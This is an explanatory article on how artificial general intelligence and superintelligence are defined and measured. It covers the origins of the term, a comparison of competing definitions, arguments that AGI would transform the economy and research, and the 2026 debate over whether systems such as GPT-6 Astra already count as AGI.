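# Artificial general intelligence as a measure of AI progress and impact

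## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that far surpasses people. Both terms refer to systems that someone might build, but researchers, companies and governments also use them as reference points for describing how far AI has come and predicting the effects of further progress.

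Neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two weeks later, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the journalist George Musser traced how the term's meaning had shifted. He pointed out that AGI had arrived several years before by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

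### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, was worried about arms races and considered what would happen if armies and factories no longer needed people. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. They had to be able to run a mine or plan a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look closer to present usage than it was.

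The term spread from a different source. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that around 2002 he and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the coinage to 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel had also considered "strong AI", the term that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred, but it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

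*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) gave that name to work "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term", and set it apart from ordinary AI research. The contrast was with narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one thing, such as filtering spam or playing chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the new term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a pejorative, since it implied that anyone working on a narrower problem was wasting their time.

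The term did not need to be precise for this purpose. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. She says pointing at the cloud is enough from a distance, but today's systems are inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Because AI abilities are uneven, she expects long gaps between when AI meets one definition and when it meets another.

The meaning of AGI has also changed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions then dropped physical work. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later mastery of the tasks a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

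### The questions that every definition has to answer

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies three hidden choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) adds a distinction between AI that can do tasks straight away and AI that can learn to do them. Two more choices matter in practice: whether to judge the model alone or together with its harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns), and whether a system must actually be doing the work or only be able to do it.

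The table compares eight definitions on these questions. Goldfeder and colleagues collected the wording of the definitions by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the AI researcher François Chollet. The definitions of high-level machine intelligence and top-human-expert-dominating AI come from surveys and forecasts, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes both. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote *Levels of AGI* (2023). *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, bases its definition on a standard psychological theory of human abilities.

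| Definition | Which tasks | Whose level | Doing or learning | Model or whole system | Must the work happen in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Doing | "Highly autonomous systems" | Left open |
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) | Most human professions | A typical human | Doing | Left open | No |
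| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" level (2023) | Most non-physical tasks | The median skilled adult | Doing, with learning new skills among the tasks | Left open | No |
| Hassabis (2024) | "Pretty much any cognitive task" | "Humans" | Doing | Left open | No |
| Chollet (2019) | A stated scope of tasks, many of them new to the system | Humans, as the reference case | Learning | Left open | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | Doing, with learning as one domain | The AI's own abilities | No |
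| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with an upper secondary education | Doing, with learning as one faculty | The whole system, with its built-in tools | No |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best professionals | Doing, including learning new skills | Left open | No |

Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks a system must be able to do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Read literally, that includes plumbing and nursing, so a system with no body might never qualify. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure cognitive ability rather than physical ability. *Levels of AGI*, from Google DeepMind, separates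 narrow systems from general ones but doesn't specify which tasks to test or how many a general system must master.

A definition that specifies which humans to compare AI with may still set a different bar than it seems to. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults and see what share of them an AI system beats on each of ten faculties. Scoring above the median on all ten is a higher bar than being typical. If the ten abilities were independent, only about one person in a thousand (one in 2 to the power of 10) would manage it. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, though still well under half. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a perfect score on their test describes someone who has mastered every area it covers, not simply a person with a degree. The surveys have a worse problem because they use one name for two different bars. Müller and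 Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. In the more recent expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, it means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

**Doing or learning.** Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. By this definition, solving a problem shows little intelligence if the system has practised on a million similar ones. Goldfeder and colleagues see an advantage in such definitions because the speed of adaptation is a natural measure, whereas a definition based on doing needs an ever-growing list of tests. But "learning" is ambiguous. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists several possible meanings: giving the model instructions and examples in its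 prompt, training it further on new material, or retraining it from scratch. A system could pass under one meaning and fail under another. A customer who only wants the finished work also has little reason to care how the system acquired the skill.

**Model or system.** Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole product, because companies often do not disclose how its parts fit together and results for a bare model are a poor guide to what people use. One drawback is that the same model seems more intelligent inside a better harness. Tools can also spoil a test: if a system looks up historical dates online, the test measures its skill at searching, not its memory. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses web search or a very long input to make up for a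 memory it lacks, and warn that such workarounds create an illusion of generality.

**Work in the world.** This last question separates capability from impact. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, and impact is the change that its use makes in the economy, science or society. A capable system may have no impact because nobody uses it, while a narrow product may change a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which earned billions without being intelligent. For that reason they reject defining AGI as any AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, an idea OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. They also warn that their own score does not directly predict automation. OpenAI separates capability from impact less clearly. It defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which sounds like impact, but in the same charter it expects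 AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI".

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a system proves theorems and writes software as well as the best specialists, does everything else about as well as an educated adult, and keeps no memory of a session after it ends.

The system is not AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires full marks in ten domains worth 10 points each. Long-term memory storage is one of those domains, so the system can score at most 90, and its brilliance at mathematics can't make up the difference because that domain is also capped at 10. They discuss almost exactly this case and say that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia". It also isn't a top-human-expert-dominating AI, because it is only ordinary outside its two specialities. It fails Hassabis's definition on most readings, because remembering last week's meeting is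 a cognitive task that people do all the time.

A system that matches an educated adult but doesn't retain what it learns between sessions could still count as "Competent" in *Levels of AGI*, which requires reaching the median skilled adult on most tasks. It can fail at some tasks and still qualify, though an educated adult may fall short of people skilled at those tasks. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on how much paid work can be split into pieces that fit inside one session, as translating a contract can but looking after a client for a year cannot. Chollet's definition depends on how quickly the system masters an unfamiliar task, so its existing expertise is almost irrelevant. Whether forgetting counts against it depends on whether acquiring a skill includes keeping it.

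The two groups could judge the same model differently if the system had a file for writing notes to its next session. Burnell and colleagues test the system with its built-in tools, so its memory score could rise, perhaps above the human median, although their human volunteers would also get notebooks. Hendrycks and colleagues would consider the file another contortion.

The example is realistic. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, they gave it full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. Aguilera Briones made a broader assessment, using five families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported under the performance-based definitions but not under three other families, and it could not be settled under the economic definitions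 without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and at least one of the verdicts should be reconsidered. For the skill-learning family, Aguilera Briones relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle tests that Chollet started. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

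### Superintelligence

The same questions apply above the human level, and one new one, which is how far above.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He did not specify what it runs on, so a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue would qualify. His 2014 book, whose definition Hendrycks and colleagues follow, compares the system with "humans" rather than the best human brains, but still requires it to greatly exceed them in virtually every domain of interest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the top level in *Levels of AGI*, "Superhuman", as outperforming 100% of humans.

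All of these compare an AI with individual people, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, compares ASI with organisations. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Part of the reason for comparing ASI with groups is that a single AI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes comparison with one person awkward. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

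The definition limits the human experts to tools from 2010 because better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, the bar would keep rising, and in the extreme case the humans could build a superintelligence and have it do the task. Nobody can run the experiment with the 2010 experts, so the definition illustrates the scale of superintelligence but can't serve as a test. Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition by human obsolescence, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to what it can do. They set this definition aside, partly because the bar might be much higher and partly because readers would take it to mean that people no longer matter.

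They can afford to be loose because they think of intelligence as a continuum, and here they lean on a formal measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It scores an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shorter programs get more weight, so simple environments count for more. No computer can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable in general, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. What they take from it is a single scale, running from weak agents up to a theoretical maximum, on which AGI and ASI are two regions a long way apart. Nothing in the formula marks out the human level. Goertzel makes the same point to Musser in plain words: "The human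 level is an arbitrary point."

Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early large language models were general but not very good, an example Musser takes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, as superintelligence because it is narrow. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are. The boundary between the two terms is therefore unclear. A system that matches the best experts in everything but doesn't surpass them is arguably a form of superintelligence in their scheme, whereas some forecasters use that standard to define AGI.

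### What a measure of AI progress is for

People want three different things from a measure like AGI, and a definition that serves one of them can be nearly useless for another.

A measure of AI progress needs degrees, because a single threshold shows no progress before a system crosses it and very little afterwards. A profile of a system's abilities can show degrees without settling where AGI begins. Burnell and colleagues propose a ten-part profile, and Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend publishing a system's whole profile alongside its total score, since the total can hide a crippling weakness.

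Predicting the effects of AGI is harder, because the measure then has to be linked to those effects. Toner notes that people often invoke AGI to mark a point after which the old rules will no longer hold. She would prefer them to name the milestone they think will cause the change. People who expect runaway progress, for instance, could name AI that does AI research without human help, and people who expect permanent job losses could name AI as adaptable as humans. Scores on psychological tests might predict either outcome, but someone would have to show that they do. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their ten faculties and performance on real work still needs evidence.

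The last use is to trigger an action, where precision matters most because someone gains or loses when the trigger fires. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, and as the software developer Simon Willison observes, an agreement like that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones would therefore ask of any such definition who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict and who certifies the result. OpenAI's charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, the company will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. Someone therefore has to forecast whether the project will succeed and judge whether its values are good enough.

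## The case for AGI as the threshold that matters

A threshold helps predict the effects of AI only if those effects change in kind when a system crosses it, and people who defend AGI as the threshold that matters believe this happens at AGI. AI that can do part of what people do makes them more productive, as earlier machines did, but AI that can do all of it could replace them in the economy and in research, and both could then grow much faster than now.

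Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes a short version of the argument in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026). He was replying to people who had started calling the AI systems of early 2026 AGI. He thinks they were wrong, and that the mistake matters because of what an actual AGI would do.

### From tools to workers

Todd notes that electricity, computers and the internet all changed how people work, yet economic output kept growing at about 2% a year. He expects AI with a narrower range of abilities than a person to be another tool of this kind. But an AI that could do almost everything a person does could act on its own, and he compares its arrival to an expansion of the labour pool.

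AGI would change how businesses can grow. An accountancy firm that buys better software gets more out of each accountant, but it still has to hire if it wants many more clients. If the software can do the whole job, including difficult phone calls, the firm can grow by paying for more computing, which lets it buy labour as it buys machines.

The AI has to do every kind of work, not just accountancy, because people who lose one kind of work can often move to another. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg offers the rule of thumb that if someone can do a job entirely through a laptop, including its camera and microphone, advanced AI will be able to do at least some of it. Plumbers are safer, because robots aren't good enough yet, and even when they are, they will take a while to become cheaper than a plumber. Most definitions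 of AGI leave out physical work, so a system could meet them while people still did a large part of the economy's work. Todd lists AI that also does physical tasks more efficiently than people as a separate and more drastic development, which would make human labour economically obsolete.

*Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), gives the fullest picture of such a worker. Aschenbrenner imagines a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could hire for almost any job that people do over the internet. Much of his argument depends on the worker being "drop-in", because firms have to reorganise themselves around a new tool, which is slow, whereas a new colleague reads the documents, joins the calls and fits in with how everyone already works. He based his forecast on existing trends. Spending on computing and improvements in algorithms were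 each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, together about a tenfold gain each year, and he expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks. On that basis he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

A company can also copy an AI worker. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy includes the memory as well as the program, so a system that has learned a job can become thousands of systems that can do it. They illustrate this with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. Economists have estimated that keeping it going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. If artificial researchers were as good as human ones, a company could increase their number about 20-fold within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

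Genewein and colleagues add that even a company with a fixed budget would need to wait little more than a year, because the effective supply of computing grows about tenfold annually. That is a bit generous, as they partly acknowledge, since the tenfold figure includes rising investment. Without that investment, better hardware (a factor of 1.5) and better algorithms (a factor of 3) give 4.5-fold annual growth, so the wait would be nearly two years. The point still holds, provided that the researchers have the equipment and data they need.

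### Research that speeds itself up

Todd's other reason for expecting a break with 2% growth is that an AI able to do nearly everything people do could also do science, including research on AI. Better AI would then speed up further improvements to AI, a loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. He thinks it could bring 100 years of scientific progress in 10.

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at Google DeepMind, expects a change of similar size. In a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026), he put the impact of AGI at ten times that of the industrial revolution, arriving ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He called it "a new human era". Neither Todd nor Hassabis derives his figure from a model. Hassabis offers his as a way of grasping the size of the change and suspects that it is too low.

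The mechanism behind these numbers is easier to assess than the numbers themselves. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems no better than human researchers would still speed up AI research, because a company could run many of them at high speed. But these digital researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish and for chip factories to be built. The feedback could be explosive or stop early, and Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which.

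The research argument also doesn't need AGI in the full sense. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion requires only that AI automate AI research. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a condensed version of his essay, describes the AGI that sets it off as a drop-in replacement for a remote machine-learning researcher or engineer. Todd agrees that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. He gave this about a 25% chance of happening before 2029 and thought fully general AI might follow soon after. If so, the acceleration in research would produce general AI, and the system to watch for would be a very good AI researcher that might be bad at many other jobs.

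Todd notes that the choice of milestone depends on what one thinks drives progress. Someone who doubts the research loop and expects better AI to come mainly from more money and computing should watch for the remote worker instead, because its earnings would pay for the next generation of systems. Like Toner, Todd would prefer people to name the capability they mean, but he assumes they will say "AGI" anyway.

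### Why human level

Todd concedes that any line between AGI and lesser systems is arbitrary, because the range of a system's abilities and its skill at each are both matters of degree. He calls human level "a natural spot to draw the line" because of the substitution argument: around that level, AI goes from being a tool that people use to being able to work without them. By human level he means the level of skilled people, since employers don't hire at random.

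Legg draws the line lower and for a different reason. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive things that people can typically do. A system that falls short of that fails at things we expect of almost anyone, and a much higher bar would exclude many people, even though we regard people as generally intelligent. His argument concerns which systems belong in the same category as human minds, not economic growth. He told Google DeepMind's podcast that he thinks of AGI as a historical point in time, and that reaching it "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world", because the typical person isn't going to invent the successor to quantum theory. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can also match the most extraordinary human achievements, and expects it several years after minimal AGI.

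Hassabis's threshold for AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. In Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he describes a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), he proposes challenging an AI to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what physicists knew in 1901. Genewein and colleagues discuss an earlier version of that challenge, about general relativity, as a possible test of superintelligence.

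"Human level" therefore covers a wide range of ability, and the promised effects require different levels within it. An AI needs the abilities of a good accountant to replace one, and may need those of an Einstein to overturn physics. A minimal AGI might do neither, so Legg's definition doesn't justify promising the industrial revolution that Hassabis describes.

A reader commented on Todd's essay that people can do more with better tools, the same problem that led Genewein and colleagues to limit their human experts to the tools of 2010. This is a good objection to treating human level as a fixed point on a scale of intelligence. It weakens the substitution argument less, because an employer choosing between an AI and an accountant compares the AI with an accountant who has the usual software.

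### The cost of using the word too early

On Todd's reading of the main definitions, the systems of early 2026 were not AGI, partly because they could not manage projects lasting more than a few days. He also writes that calling present systems AGI is "rhetorically deflationary". If people are told that AGI is here and life goes on much as before, they will ask what the fuss was about and discount warnings about later systems that could do far more.

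Hassabis thinks AI is somewhat overhyped in the short run and badly underappreciated over ten years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he has acknowledged choosing some of his more urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously.

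When people use "AGI" to warn of dramatic change, they can end up reserving the term for systems that cause such change, which makes their prediction true by definition. Legg saw some early users of the term partly do this. They thought of AGI as distant and transformative, and defined it in terms of economic growth. Todd mostly avoids the problem by defining AGI through abilities and then arguing for the effects, which leaves open the possibility that a system has the abilities but not the effects.

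### One step or a series of changes

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, write that if AI progress keeps accelerating, the image of "a single transformative step change" brought about by human-level AGI "could be inaccurate". They think a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology may be the better picture.

Genewein and colleagues argue, in part, that large changes can begin before AGI. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which work that only a few organisations can afford now becomes an ordinary purchase, even if the best systems never improve. They allow that costs may fall more slowly in practice, for instance if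 the most useful work keeps moving to larger and more expensive models. AI that falls short of AGI by their definition has already proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It has also proposed a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and translated a program of some 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

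They also don't expect the changes to stop at AGI. Legg argues that the brain is unlikely to be the upper limit of intelligence, since it runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres a second. A data centre can draw 200 megawatts, ten million times as much, and its signals can travel at the speed of light. Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI is less likely to stop at human level than to level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly through it into a weak form of superintelligence. If the transition is smooth, little may change on the day a system reaches AGI.

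Hassabis's preferred path to AGI also supports this view. He told his Stanford audience that, if he could have chosen, he would have built AGI slowly in a shared research facility like CERN, taking perhaps ten years longer. He thought society could still have benefited in the meantime from specialised systems like AlphaFold, his company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which three million researchers use.

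None of this refutes the substitution argument, but it makes the change less abrupt. Legg expects AI to go from useful tool to serious worker over a few years, sooner in some fields than others. His example is a software project that once needed 100 engineers and soon needs 20. By Todd's distinction, those 20 are still people using tools, even though 80 jobs have gone. Substitution can therefore happen gradually, well before any system can do everything.

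### What evidence could settle

How a firm expands is a better test of whether AI has become a worker than a fall in headcount, since better tools alone could produce the cut from 100 engineers to 20 in Legg's example. If the firm must hire another 20 engineers to double its output, AI is still a tool, though a very good one. If it can double its output by renting more computing power and hiring nobody, it has in effect added workers. Employers' records could show which is happening in each occupation.

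Todd suggests a similar test for AI research, in which AI has taken over the work when progress would slow more if a laboratory stopped using AI than if it fired all its human researchers. A laboratory is unlikely to run this test by firing its researchers, but it could compare teams that have the latest systems with teams that don't. Faster growth in the whole economy can also be tested, but only later, because the statistics would record the change after it had begun. Hassabis finds it astounding that economists ask him where AI is in the GDP figures. The question is fair, because the theory predicts growth beyond anything on record, but it would also predict a small effect while AI is still a tool.

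People can set the threshold for AGI at the level of the typical adult, the skilled professional or Einstein. No measurement can show which of these the word really means, but evidence can show whether a choice is useful. If hiring and research change sharply around the time AI matches skilled professionals in every field, Todd's threshold will have been useful. If they change in software one year, in law a few years later and in plumbing long after that, a separate threshold for each field would have been more informative.

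## The case that AGI already exists

Todd and Hassabis treat AGI as still to come. Others believe it has already arrived, usually because they set the threshold at the general intelligence of an ordinary person and think current AI systems have passed it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an early version of the argument published in Noema, compares the first large AI models with ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but engineers could program it for many kinds of calculation, unlike predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer, and people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. On this argument, people will one day see the first large AI models in the same way, because later models will only improve on a generality the first ones already had.

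### The commentary in Nature

In February 2026 Nature published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. A system needs enough breadth (abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (good performance in those domains). In extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think it is enough that some cases are clear, since humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

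They spend much of their argument rejecting requirements that they think people impose only on machines. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes four. An AI need not be perfect, since few experts know everything even in their own field, and it need not master every domain, since nobody does. It need not resemble a human mind, because the brain is only one way to build an intelligent system. It also need not surpass people, since that would make it a superintelligence.

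Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached both of these tiers. The superhuman tier calls for revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they don't require for general intelligence because so few people make one. They add that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, and without looking inside their heads.

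Chen and colleagues answer most objections by arguing that we would still consider a person or other being intelligent if it had the same limitation. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and state them confidently. Models need far more data than a child does to learn a concept, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Models do not set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly and spoke only when asked. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we had only communicated with it by radio. To the objection that models have no picture of the world, Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

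### Objections to the commentary

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric bias to require control of a body, which is one of the things humans can do. This inconsistency is minor, since most definitions of AGI leave out physical skills.

The oracle is a weaker reply. Will Conner, another commenter, suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, which an oracle doesn't do. Chen and colleagues offer the oracle as an example but give no reason to think general intelligence doesn't require this ability. The ability matters especially for the economic argument, because an employee who never noticed that something needed doing would be a poor replacement for one who did.

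Tim Maudlin goes further and denies that behaviour could ever be enough to show intelligence. In principle, a look-up table with a stored reply to every possible input could pass any test taken through a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent. When we judge that other people are intelligent, we also know that they have human brains and are not cheating with a phone. Maudlin thinks this makes the same behaviour better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine.

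An accountancy firm that only wants correct accounts should still care about that argument if a machine that reaches right answers differently from people also makes different mistakes. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite evidence of such a difference in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their ratings often agreed. Where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. Pointing out that humans also make mistakes is therefore a weak defence if humans are better at recognising when they might be wrong.

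Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations. But Goertzel and Pennachin used the term to contrast with narrow AI, and today's systems are plainly not narrow. By the spring of 2026, the physicist who invented the term had said that AGI was here, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

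### What Huang and Brockman claimed

Company executives have made the same claim with much less argument. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI was already here. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), his standard was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. After the interview, Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists suspect companies like the term because its vagueness makes progress towards it easy to claim.

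TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that in August Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he posted on X that "AGI has arrived". This time he gave no definition. He did say that OpenAI had used 100,000 Nvidia chips for training, after deleting a post that said 300,000, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang may believe what he wrote, but he sells the chips, and nobody can check his claim without criteria.

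Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. In the spring he had described himself as "70 to 80% there", and at the Astra launch he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported. When journalists pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI's launch page doesn't declare Astra to be AGI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently dismissed the term as irrelevant marketing.

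### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests for general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) separates what Astra has done from what other systems have done.

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. The test's makers said they weren't claiming that Astra was AGI.

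For two of the oldest ideas, the AGI Society relies on earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. The other is the Lovelace test, which a system passes by producing something its designers can't explain from how they built it. It is reasonable to expect Astra, a newer model, to do at least as well, but that is an inference rather than a measurement.

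The physical tests are further out of reach. In the coffee test, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, and the robot student test also requires a body. The AGI Society reports evaluations of Astra in areas such as reasoning, browsing and cybersecurity, but none of physical tasks. Nils Nilsson's proposed employment test concerns whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. The closest evidence is Astra's scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows.

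Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports that the AGI Society concluded the published evidence did not yet establish that Astra was AGI. This conclusion leaves open whether Astra would pass tests it has not been given.

The AGI Society also included a test that began as a bet between Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. They set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed to let a panel of judges decide whether AI could do at least eight of them by then. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even only if the chance of success is about 91%. After Huang's post, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma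 que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026).

The ten tasks come from two essays in which Marcus proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence that matches leading humans. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. This is a fair objection to using the bet to refute Chen and colleagues, because their claim concerns ordinary people, most of whom would presumably fail a test meant for leading humans.

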